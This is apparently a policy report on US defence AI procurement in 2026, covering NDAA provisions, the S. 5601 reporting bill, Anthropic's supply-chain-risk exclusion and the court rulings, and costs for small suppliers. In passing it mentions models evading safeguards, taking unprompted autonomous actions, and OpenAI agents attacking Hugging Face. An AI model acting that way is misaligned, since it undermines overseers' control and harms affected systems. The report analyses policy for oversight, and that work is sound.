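Congress has given the intelligence agencies, several of which belong to the defence department, more specific duties. *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions* (Toh, 2025) describes two sections of the fiscal year 2026 defence authorisation act, the annual law that sets defence policy. Section 6602 requires agency heads to track how their AI performs on criteria that include safety, fairness and lawfulness. Section 6603 calls for testing standards based on similar criteria for widely available models such as ChatGPT.

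Toh considers this framework "threadbare" compared with the Biden administration's guidance, which listed specific risks and called for evaluation by an independent reviewing authority. But that guidance also let agencies waive its safeguards freely. President Trump rescinded the Biden memorandum in June 2026. The duties Congress created remain, but their effect depends largely on how each agency defines terms such as "safety".

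### The evaluation standards due in October 2026

In August 2026 SamSearch, a company that sells software to government contractors, reported that the White House science office would introduce new standards by October for evaluating AI purchases. SamSearch lists only a social media post as its source. The claim probably comes from the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June.

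Section 5(f) of the memorandum gave the Secretary of Defense, acting through the NSA's director, and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days to submit standard methods for testing and evaluating AI. The deadline was therefore 3 October, the date SamSearch gives. However, the defence and intelligence officials write the methods, while the science adviser and the National Cyber Director review them. The section does not require anyone to use the methods before buying a model, and it calls for publication only "where appropriate". It is unclear whether the officials met the deadline.

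Shared testing methods would make a purchase condition easier to write, because a contracting officer could cite a standard test instead of designing one. They could also save developers from repeating similar tests for every agency. Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* (2026) predicts that the memorandum's broader policies will become contract requirements. The memorandum also calls for a plan that includes an AI "test range" for national security uses, if money is available.

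### Control over updates and withdrawal

One of those policies could stop suppliers from replacing a tested model with an untested one, a problem that OMB's civilian rules do not solve. Section 2(c) requires agencies to ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company can materially modify an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. If a contract enforces this, the tested version stays in place until officials accept a new one.

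The section is also meant to prevent a company from disabling the system or blocking its use. Suppose a developer discovers that its model sometimes invents coordinates when a map is incomplete. Normally it could withdraw the model that afternoon and release a corrected version the next day. Under a strict clause, it would first have to persuade officials to agree, and the military might keep using the faulty model in the meantime. A contract could allow emergency fixes if the supplier notifies officials immediately, though officials might worry that a supplier would use the exception to reimpose its own limits on use.

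The memorandum also directs agency heads to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies (including subcontractors) that repeatedly act against its policies. The policies require AI to be reliable and controllable, so a supplier of persistently unreliable models could in theory lose its contracts. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year, including for "test and evaluation arrangements", so the government could keep testing a developer's models after it stops buying them for ordinary use.

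### Section 1513 and the security of models

The 2026 defence authorisation act has numerous provisions on cyber security and AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Section 1513, the provision most directly aimed at suppliers, calls for a framework of cyber and physical security standards for AI systems, which the defence department is to apply to contractors through its procurement rules.

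Such a framework would govern how well a company protects a model from theft and tampering. This helps safety somewhat, because someone who steals a model's trained parameters can remove its safeguards and use it without supervision. But a developer could protect a model perfectly and still know very little about what it can do.

Little public evidence shows how far the department has got with the framework. In October 2026 Republican Senator Jim Banks wrote to the Secretary of Defense and OMB director Vought, asking for closer oversight of developers. According to IANS's *US senator warns of China threat in military AI models*, he wanted the department to find out what counterintelligence measures developers have, which assets they consider most sensitive and how they control employees' access. He would have had less reason to ask if a working framework already supplied this information,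 though the letter does not show that work on it has stalled.

### The October 2026 guidance on "unbiased" AI

The department has made more visible progress on political neutrality. On 20 October 2026 John Tenaglia, its principal director for contracting policy, issued guidance that applies the Trump administration's "unbiased AI" principles to defence purchases. It came more than seven months after the deadline that OMB's memorandum, M-26-04, had set for agencies to update their procurement policies. The Vanguard USA (2026), drawing on DefenseScoop's reporting, describes its three templates:

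1. a memorandum in which the office that needs the model chooses what the supplier must disclose;
2. standard language for the solicitation, listing the documents that bidders must provide;
3. contract language for the statement of work, which sets out what the supplier has to do.

If a Navy office wanted a chatbot to answer sailors' questions about pay, it would use the first template to decide how much information to request from the supplier. For a low-risk chatbot, the office might need only the four items that M-26-04 requires in every solicitation. For a riskier use, officials could also ask about training, evaluations and safeguards, MeriTalk reports. As under the civilian rules, the purpose is to judge whether the model is truthful and neutral.

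If the chatbot later gave an apparently partisan answer, officials could send the supplier a written notice, and the supplier would have 15 business days to respond. If the supplier then failed to take the required corrective action, the department could treat this as a breach of a material term of the contract. The response period leaves time to investigate an odd answer about politics, but it would be far too long if a model were leaking secrets or attacking other systems.

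Offices can tailor the templates to the complexity and risk of each purchase. The guidance also covers subcontractors and acknowledges that how much suppliers know about a model depends on their relationship with its developer. Lyskawa (2026), in *DOD's New AI Procurement Guidance Could Stifle Competition*, warns that officials could apply the guidance's broad wording unevenly.

#### Classified and other national security systems

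M-26-04 exempts national security systems, which include classified networks, but encourages agencies to apply its principles to them where practicable. DefenseScoop's report does not say whether Tenaglia's guidance goes further. He sent it to US Cyber Command and Special Operations Command, which rely heavily on such systems, but this does not settle the question because both also buy ordinary office software. If the guidance keeps the exemption, the templates would not be compulsory for the May 2026 agreements, which put models on classified networks.

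M-26-04 also exempts models that agencies acquire under free, open-source licences, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*. The department could therefore download an open-weight model without asking for these documents, but a paid contract to adapt or run the model might not be exempt.

A separate directive, in Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy, gave the department's AI office 90 days to create benchmarks for "model objectivity" as "a primary procurement criterion". It also called for an "any lawful use" term in AI contracts. R Street Institute's *Tech leader*, which quotes the directive, includes the objection that it is unclear what objectivity means when a model assesses an enemy's intentions or recommends targets. The benchmarks could decide who wins a contract, but they would test models for objectivity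 rather than safety. The accounts of the October guidance describe documents and complaint procedures and do not mention the benchmarks.

### S. 5601, a bill to set rules through contracts

Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, introduced S. 5601, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, on 29 September 2026. It would require the Secretary of Defense to write reporting rules for large AI suppliers within 180 days after the bill becomes law. Congress would use the department's buying power to set rules for developers without first passing an industry-wide law.

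#### Who the bill would cover

According to The Vanguard USA (2026), a company would have to meet two tests. It must hold or seek defence AI contracts worth at least $100 million in total. It must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over the previous three years, counting affiliated companies, or use a model from a company that has.

A frontier developer with a $200 million award would meet the first test if the bill counts a contract's maximum value, and would almost certainly meet the second. The same would be true of a software firm with a $150 million contract for a product built on that developer's model, even if the firm did little AI research itself. If the firm had only a $40 million contract, it would not be covered. Because the bill adds contracts together, a supplier could not avoid the threshold by splitting one large deal into several small ones.

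The spending test could also miss important companies. A young developer might put a capable open-weight model on classified networks before it had spent $1 billion. A developer that sells only through the software firm might have no direct duty either, so the software firm would have to report on security inside another company's laboratory.

In June, Gillibrand introduced a related bill, the Secure and Accountable Military AI Act. MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use* describes it as restricting AI in nuclear weapons, domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Vincent traces the notification system in S. 5601 to this bill, which appears to be S. 4656. As published by the U.S. Congress, S. 4656 defines a "covered contractor" as any company that develops or provides a frontier model to the department under an AI contract. The definition has no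 spending threshold, so it would include a small developer with a powerful model.

#### What suppliers would report

Suppliers would have to describe how they vet staff, control access to model weights (the trained parameters), secure their supply chains and prevent theft, and to report incidents such as espionage or sabotage. Model behaviour is the most important item for safety evaluation. Vincent reports that companies would have to disclose cases in which a model had evaded safeguards, taken "unprompted autonomous actions" or behaved in other concerning ways.

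| What the supplier would do | When |
|---|---|
| Submit the required information | With any bid |
| Certify that it remains accurate and complete | At least every 90 days |
| Report an acute national security risk, such as stolen model weights | Within 72 hours |
| Report a material vulnerability or worrying model behaviour | Within 7 days of discovering that it is material |

A supplier on a two-year contract would certify its information at least eight times. The Secretary of Defense would have seven days after a 72-hour notice to inform the House and Senate armed services committees.

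The bill would cover more of a developer's internal work than GSA's civilian clause does. For example, OpenAI would probably have had to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The regular certifications would also make it riskier to hide such an event, because the False Claims Act could apply to a false certification.

#### Reports without a required test

S. 5601 calls for information but does not require a model to take or pass a test. A supplier could disclose that its model had repeatedly evaded safeguards and still win the contract. Officials could count the disclosure against the supplier when comparing bids, but the published accounts of the bill do not mention any behaviour that would disqualify a model.

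This could penalise careful developers. If one company tests a model for months and finds ten cases of troubling behaviour while a rival barely tests and finds none, the rival's report looks better. The department could correct for this by also requiring bidders to describe their tests and state how many hours they spent on them. The seven-day deadline has a related weakness, because it starts only when the company discovers that a problem is material, and a company may take a long time to reach that conclusion.

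For a large developer, reporting costs little compared with a contract worth $100 million or more, and it does not delay a product's release. The developer mainly gives up secrecy about its security and its failures. Most would probably accept this, so the bill's modest demands may help it work. The American AI Security Act, by contrast, would have the NSA examine whether models could help with cyber attacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. MeriTalk reports that the NSA's 30-day review could be extended by another 30 days, though a developer could release its model if the government missed the deadline.

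S. 5601 went to the Senate Armed Services Committee, which writes the Senate's version of the defence authorisation act. The bill's sponsors could try to add it to that act, which Congress passes nearly every year.

### The 2027 defence authorisation act

The accounts of the House and Senate versions of the 2027 act do not mention a duty on AI suppliers like the one in S. 5601. The closest provision, in the House bill, would create a department-wide programme to identify, track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* describes the programme as covering problems in development, testing, procurement and use. The department would need information from suppliers to run the programme well, so it might eventually add reporting terms to contracts.

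Other provisions aim to get AI into use faster. MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup* mentions a framework for quickly bringing models onto the department's AI platforms and giving them security authorisation. MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms* reports that the Senate committee's version would set up a department-wide system for deploying AI agents and standardise security risk management across the armed services. A single process would make it easier to add one safety test for every service, but neither article mentions such a test.

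The House bill might also make new conditions slightly harder to impose. Field (2026) notes in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* that section 803 would limit which procurement clauses apply to commercial products. Developers sell many of their models commercially, so a safety clause might need an explicit exception.

A June 2026 amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) uses the same term as S. 5601, "covered artificial intelligence contractors". It would have the Secretary of Defense issue voluntary guidance on reducing the risk of espionage and insider threats, and then assess those risks within a year. S. 5601 provides for similar guidance in addition to its compulsory reports.

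The House passed its bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206. In the Senate, a vote to begin debate had failed on 14 July, partly because Democrats objected to military action involving Iran. On 15 October the Senate's text was still the committee's version, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). The two chambers still had to agree on a final text, so the sponsors of S. 5601 had some time to get its reporting duties included.

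## The exclusion of Anthropic from US defence contracts

Anthropic had been letting the government test its models since 2024, and the Department of Defense ran its own tests on each Claude model before using it. The department still excluded the company in March 2026, after Anthropic refused an "any lawful use" term that would have overridden its usage policy. The department relied on two laws. By the end of September, one court had ruled against the department under the first law, and another had ruled for it under the second.

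### How the dispute developed

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the history, most of it undisputed. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and since March 2025 the defence department had used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. The department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months. Anthropic's usage policy for defence work allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a human decision.

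In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Defense Department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's general AI platform. The department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made this demand general policy by ordering officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

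Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the department's technology chief. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for use in autonomous weapons, where mistakes could be grave. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to stay within the law would not have met his concern about surveillance.

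At a meeting with Amodei on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare it essential to national security and force it to supply Claude without restrictions. On 26 February Amodei publicly refused, saying Anthropic could not accept "in good conscience".

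More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Department of Defense and similar users to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply chain risk and that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to their defence contracts, such as payroll.

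On 3 March Hegseth signed the formal designations under two laws:

- **10 U.S.C. § 3252**, which Congress passed in 2010, lets the department exclude risky suppliers from sensitive national security systems.
- **The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA)** lets agencies exclude a source from contracts and subcontracts.

Two days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all department systems within 180 days, or by about 1 September. The order also barred contractors from using the products in their work for the department.

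Civilian agencies had already begun to act on Trump's post. GSA took Claude off its USAi platform on the day of the post, and offices in the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, removed Anthropic's products in early March. Neither GSA nor the Commerce offices cited a bad test result.

The military did not stop using Claude immediately. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), citing CNBC, says Claude supported US operations in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed. By early October the department had said that it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products", including in Palantir's Maven Smart System. Asked on 20 November whether the department still used Claude, Michael said it did not use it for "war activities", supply chain work or the things Anthropic refused to do. His answer did not rule out other uses, and in May he had described Anthropic's Mythos model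 as a separate matter that the whole government was handling.

### The department's case

An officer who relies on a model during an operation needs to know that it will do what the officer asks. The department had some evidence that Claude might not. In 2025 Claude had refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the public health agency. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders also said in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a usage restriction. There might be no time for such a call if a missile were approaching.

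Then an Anthropic executive asked a military software vendor about Claude's use in an operation, and defence officials afterwards questioned whether they could depend on Claude. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that press accounts Anthropic put into the court record identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro.

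The best argument for the department appears in the only outside brief supporting the government in the Washington case, filed by the America First Policy Institute (AFPI). AFPI argues that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public, and that a vendor able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it doesn't intend sabotage. Most people would not want a software company to decide which lawful military operations go ahead, and a different company might set much worse limits than Anthropic did.

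The department also needed to deal with contractors, because ending its own contract would not have removed Claude from the products they supplied. Michael said on CNBC that Anthropic's terms barred weapons development, so companies that make weapons could not use Claude for their work. But RedState lists weapons development among the uses Anthropic allowed. The two may be describing different versions of the terms, but if RedState is right, this part of Michael's argument is much weaker.

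In his memorandum of 2 March, the only analysis behind the designations, Michael also warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation, and that the department would be running a "black box controlled by a hostile party". In court the department dropped the claim about interference during operations and argued instead that Anthropic might hide something in a future model. This concern is reasonable, because tests can miss behaviour that appears only in rare situations, but it applies to every developer, and the department conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque model.

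### Anthropic's case

Anthropic's restrictions on defence use existed only in its contracts, and the company had no technical means of enforcing them. It could not see the department's prompts, and it could not alter or shut down a model after delivering it. To change Claude's behaviour, it would have had to train a new model, which the department would have tested before deciding whether to use it.

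The earlier incidents also look less serious when examined in detail. The CDC had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. Before the designations, Amodei told the department that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the operation its executive had asked about. He also repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

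Some of the government's conduct is hard to reconcile with fear of sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to force Anthropic to keep supplying Claude, which would make little sense if he thought Claude was dangerous. On 4 March, the day after the formal designations, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos.

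Anthropic therefore argues that the government punished it for keeping safeguards and defending them in public. The best evidence is Michael's memorandum, which lists Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the company's risk level had risen, even though how a company talks to journalists has little to do with whether its software is safe to run.

These points considerably weaken the charge of sabotage, but they don't settle who should decide how the models are used. A department that honours its contracts would have to obey the two restrictions even if Anthropic could not enforce them.

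### Two laws, two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because each designation had to be challenged in a different court. In the California case, Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March but allowed the department to stop buying Claude by ordinary lawful means. The FASCSA designation stayed in force, and in April the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, declined to suspend it. The court weighed what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the military during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

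| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | FASCSA |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Hostile intent | Necessary | Unnecessary |
| Free speech | The government retaliated for Anthropic's public statements | The department acted over a contract term |
| Fair process | Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond first | Prompt notice and a later chance to respond were enough |
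| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation lawful, by two votes to one |

#### The California ruling

Section 3252 concerns the risk that an adversary may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. Lin held that Congress meant the law to cover covert acts and hacking, so an open argument about contract terms did not qualify. The law also required Hegseth to determine that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available and to explain this to Congress, but Lin found only boilerplate statements to that effect.

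On free speech, the department argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the term quietly. Lin disagreed, because the restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone in the department calling them a security risk, and officials did so only after the dispute became public. She also relied on the timing, since the government acted the day after Amodei's statement. The timing alone proves little, because that statement was also Anthropic's formal refusal of the term. The hostile language in the posts and in Michael's memorandum is stronger evidence.

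Lin wrote that the department was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". But she found that it had acted unlawfully by punishing Anthropic in ways that went beyond choosing another supplier. These included Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings, which the department conceded had no legal basis.

#### The D.C. Circuit ruling

In No. 26-1049, the D.C. Circuit had to decide whether the word "manipulate" in FASCSA implies bad intent. The law applies where anyone might sabotage a product, maliciously add functions to it, take data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic argued that the surrounding words show that "manipulate" does imply bad intent. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, rejected this. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude's design whenever it trains the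 model not to do certain tasks. Katsas called such manipulation a "certainty" rather than a risk. He accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but considered them irrelevant under this law.

The majority then asked only whether Hegseth's judgement was reasonable. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority read ambiguities in the law in the government's favour because national security was at stake. It found enough evidence in the refusals at one agency and the dispute over the military operation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) criticises this reasoning, noting that Anthropic had resolved the refusals and that the government had abandoned its claim about interference with deployed models.

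Both courts can be right about the supply chain laws, because Congress worded them differently. According to myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, the appeals judges said they had "no quarrel" with the California ruling on that point. The findings on speech are harder to reconcile. The D.C. majority agreed that Anthropic had engaged in protected speech and had suffered harm, but found that the failed negotiation was the cause. Lin found retaliation in much the same events, although her case also included the president's order and the ban on commercial dealings, which went much further than the FASCSA designation.

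Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to Steptoe, she read FASCSA as requiring the same malicious intent as § 3252 and would therefore have held that the department used FASCSA unlawfully. Her reading gives the law a clear limit. Under the majority's reading, every developer that trains a model to refuse anything "manipulates" it, so in practice the choice of whom to exclude depends on the defence secretary's view of the risk. But the majority's reading fits the phrase "any person" better, and it lets the department act against a supplier whose product is unreliable for innocent reasons.

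Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, Katsas had worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Rao had called it "a fundamental black box". These are good reasons to test a model thoroughly, but not to exclude one developer while keeping its competitors, whose models are also unpredictable.

The ruling covers only defence work, so civilian agencies may still buy from Anthropic. It is unclear how widely the ruling applies to contractors. Steptoe notes that the department had not posted a formal exclusion order on the government's contracting website, which it must do to apply the exclusion broadly.

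### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). To illustrate the worry, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether the department could also call a logistics firm a supply chain risk for refusing to send its employees into a war zone without enough protection.

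A week later 17 former national security officials, who had served under presidents of both parties, filed a brief supporting the request. They included Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence, and Jake Sullivan and Susan Rice, former national security advisers. According to MeriTalk, the brief mainly argues two points. The first is that officials assembled the reasons for Hegseth's decision after he announced it on 27 February, which the brief calls "the hallmark of pretext". The dates support this, since Michael wrote his memorandum three days after the announcement. The second is that developers cannot keep their safety commitments if "any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation".

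The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November. According to Foretek (2026), it said the case raised no broadly significant legal questions. That is hard to accept when two federal courts have disagreed about whether the government punished a major company for its speech.

Full-court rehearings are rare, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks the dissent and the California ruling improve Anthropic's chances. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, considers a rehearing likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for that prediction. News reports up to early December mention no decision on the petition.

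### What testing did for Anthropic

The department had independent evidence of how Claude behaved. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the department and outside cloud providers ran security tests and their own evaluations on every new Claude model before approving it. Evaluators gave the model prompts that imitated real tasks and compared its answers with baselines and human responses. Anthropic did not conduct or supervise these tests, and only answered questions and responded to feedback.

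These tests helped Anthropic in California. Lin pointed out that the government had offered no evidence that its own testing was too weak to find hidden flaws, and that nothing in the record showed its audit of the Claude models already in use had found malicious changes. But the D.C. Circuit could uphold the exclusion without finding that Claude had failed a test. Under its reading of FASCSA, a model that does well in every evaluation can still pose a supply chain risk because its developer trained it to refuse some tasks.

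A supplier therefore has to both pass testing and accept the department's terms of use. Agreeing to a test may considerably raise a developer's chance of winning the contract (*p* in the earlier calculation) if it accepts the terms. But if it is certain to refuse them, *p* is zero however well its model does on the test. A developer that expects to disagree with the department about use has no reason to submit to a test for the sake of a defence contract.

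Anthropic briefed officials at several agencies about Mythos before releasing it outside the company. According to news reports that Lin cites, the defence department's own National Security Agency began deploying Mythos around April. Showing officials the model early may have kept some agencies willing to work with Anthropic despite its exclusion from defence contracts, though Mythos's unusual hacking abilities would have attracted them anyway.

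Anthropic's own testing helped produce the restriction that led to its exclusion, because Amodei based his position partly on what the company had learned about Claude's failures. Ordinarily a buyer would welcome a supplier's warning that its product is not ready for a dangerous job. Under an "any lawful use" term, the supplier can still give that warning but cannot make the buyer act on it. If the supplier insists on the limit, it may lose the business, while a rival that never tested its model for that job would have nothing to warn about. A department that wants honest evaluations should promise not to penalise bidders for reporting such limits, even if it keeps the final decision on use.

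### Whether the case discourages safeguards

The former officials' warning about safeguards has a sound basis in the D.C. ruling. By the majority's reasoning, training a model to refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent is "manipulation" just as much as training it to refuse to select targets. The defence secretary would still have to find a significant security risk before excluding a developer. There is no sign that the department objects to such refusals in public products, but the ruling leaves developers dependent on the department's restraint.

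The department describes the dispute as one about control. Michael complained on CNBC about what Anthropic would not allow in its "terms of service", but did not object to safety testing. On this view, the department's own safeguards override the supplier's, and the military can adopt as many limits as it likes, provided it chooses them itself.

The distinction between limits on use and safeguards is not sharp, because a limit on use is itself a safeguard if the model is unreliable. But it helps predict which of a developer's practices will come under pressure. A developer that sells to the military has good reason to avoid contractual vetoes and public arguments with its customer, but much less reason to weaken the refusals in its public chatbot or stop testing for dangerous capabilities.

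#### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI announced its own defence agreement within hours of the break with Anthropic. It accepted wording based on lawful use, together with what Amodei's leaked memorandum to his staff calls a "safety layer". Amodei dismissed this as "safety theater". He was writing about a competitor on the day he lost his largest government customer, which is reason to treat his description with some caution. But he had a point about enforcement, because if the law sets the limit, the protection against surveillance is only as strong as the law, and Anthropic had objected that the law had not kept up.

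The surveillance terms that Altman added in March suggest that a supplier could still obtain some limits after the department excluded Anthropic for insisting on its own. OpenAI's wording may have been weaker, or the department may have objected more to Anthropic's public criticism than to its limits. Michael's email of 4 March fits the second explanation, since he thought an agreement with Anthropic was also close.

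OpenAI's contract therefore suggests that the department can replace a supplier's fixed prohibition with terms that depend on the law and on later negotiation. It is only weak evidence that the case eliminated safeguards.

#### Other developers

The eight companies that joined the department's classified networks in May accepted "lawful operational use". In February, before any designation, Hegseth had told Amodei that the department's other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns. If that was true, some of these companies would have accepted the wording regardless of how Anthropic was treated.

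Employees seem to have been more worried than their companies' contracts suggest. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) lists a brief supporting Anthropic that OpenAI and Google staff filed in a personal capacity. In the California case, 38 people who work on AI warned that the government's actions could "chill" professional debate about the risks of AI. Trade associations for government contractors said their members feared similar treatment. These groups wanted Anthropic to win, and their fears do not show that any developer has removed a safeguard or cancelled a test. However, outsiders would probably not see whether developers have become more cautious in private negotiations.

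Civilian purchasing has moved in the other direction. GSA proposed a similar licence in March, about a week after the designations, but retreated from it in June after industry objected.

The cost of refusing also affects how far other developers will follow Anthropic's example. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures could eliminate between half and all of its defence-related revenue and cost it several billion dollars in 2026. Lin's order blocked the broadest measures, so nobody can check that estimate. On 19 November Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by listing its shares, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. A company of that size can afford to lose the department as a customer, but a start-up with one large defence contract would find it much harder to refuse.

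## Effects on competition between large and small suppliers

Small suppliers are also at a disadvantage when they accept the government's conditions, because much of the cost of testing and paperwork is fixed. Somebody has to read the contract, prepare the documents, answer the agency's questions and help evaluators get the system running. This takes almost as long for a small contract as for a large one.

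Suppose the safety evaluation costs $2 million. That is 1% of sales for a supplier that sells $200 million a year to the government, but four times the sales of one that sells $500,000. If the smaller firm normally keeps 20 cents of each dollar as profit, it would need $10 million in government sales to cover the cost. It would probably stay out of the market unless it expected to grow quickly or could use the test results to win private customers.

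Few small firms would face a bill that large for safety evaluation today. Under GSA's clause, the government runs its own tests, and a firm that builds a product on Gemini does not have to pay to test Gemini's knowledge of chemistry. Small suppliers mostly pay for lawyers, paperwork and data security.

### What security certification costs

The best official figures come from the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), the Department of Defense's scheme for checking that suppliers protect sensitive information. It does not examine what an AI model can do, but it is a check that a supplier can't skip if the contract requires it. The department published these estimates with its rule for the scheme in October 2024:

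| Requirement | Small firm | Larger firm |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1: yearly self-assessment | About $6,000 | About $4,000 |
| Level 2: outside assessment, with yearly confirmations, over three years | About $105,000 | About $118,000 |
| Level 3: engineering work, one-off | $2.7 million | $21.1 million |
| Level 3: engineering work, each year | $490,000 | $4.1 million |

At Level 2, a small firm pays almost 90% as much as a larger one. Spread over three years, the cost is about $35,000 a year, which is 7% of revenue for the supplier with $500,000 in sales and roughly 0.02% for the one with $200 million. At Level 1, the small firm pays more than the larger one, partly because it is more likely to need outside help.

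A larger firm pays about eight times as much in engineering costs at Level 3 because it has more computers and staff to protect. The assessment itself is close to a fixed cost, while the cost of meeting the standard grows with the firm. The same should be roughly true of AI. Evaluating a small developer's model should cost about as much as evaluating a large developer's, but a firm with more products and customers has more to fix if the result is bad.

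The Level 2 figures are probably too low for a firm starting from nothing, because the department left out the cost of putting the security measures in place. It reasoned that earlier contract rules already required them.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in *Cloud Security* (2024) that estimates of the cost of FedRAMP authorisation varied widely and that some were in the millions of dollars. GAO found that agencies did not track these costs consistently and recommended that the Office of Management and Budget tell them how to do so. Some cloud providers also had trouble finding an agency to sponsor them. Companies that agencies already know can find a sponsor more easily.

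This evidence does not measure how many bidders such requirements drive away. GAO reported in 2021 that the number of small businesses winning defence contracts fell by 43% between fiscal years 2011 and 2020, even though the Department of Defense was spending more with small businesses overall. CMMC requirements did not appear in contracts until November 2025, so they cannot have caused that fall. Because numbers were falling before CMMC, a further decline after a new rule takes effect would not by itself show that the rule caused it.

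### Tests that suppliers cannot see in advance

Small firms' main complaint about GSA's June draft, made in ACT's *Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026), was that they could not find out what the government would test. ACT represents small and medium-sized technology companies, though Bloomberg reported in 2022 that more than half of the group's funding came from Apple.

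Under that draft, a supplier might not see the test methods until the government was already ending its contract and charging it for decommissioning. The draft also set no minimum time for the supplier to fix the problem before that happened. ACT argues that suppliers would raise their prices to cover this risk and that small firms, which often lack large legal departments, would be the first to stop bidding.

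The argument is plausible, although ACT offers no figures for it. A large developer with hundreds of contracts can absorb one unexpected termination, whereas a firm with two contracts would lose half its government work. ACT accepts that suppliers could train a model to pass any test they had seen in full, so it asks for a general description of the benchmarks when the contract is signed, which the government could not later change. A government could do this for safety evaluation without disclosing the questions, for example by telling suppliers to prepare for a test of whether the model helps novices synthesise toxic chemicals.

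ACT also found two mistakes in the draft that would have hurt competition or testing. The first was an exemption for a "common commercial product" containing an LLM, which might have covered a famous chatbot but would not have covered a small firm's specialised medical model. The final clause instead exempts commercial products in which the LLM is incidental, so chatbots of any size should not qualify.

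GSA's draft clause also defined an "LLM Developer" partly as someone who tests a model, so an independent security researcher could have become responsible for keeping that model neutral. Few researchers would have accepted the work on those terms. GSA has since removed the definition, although Mondaq points out that the final clause still mentions the old supply-chain roles without defining them.

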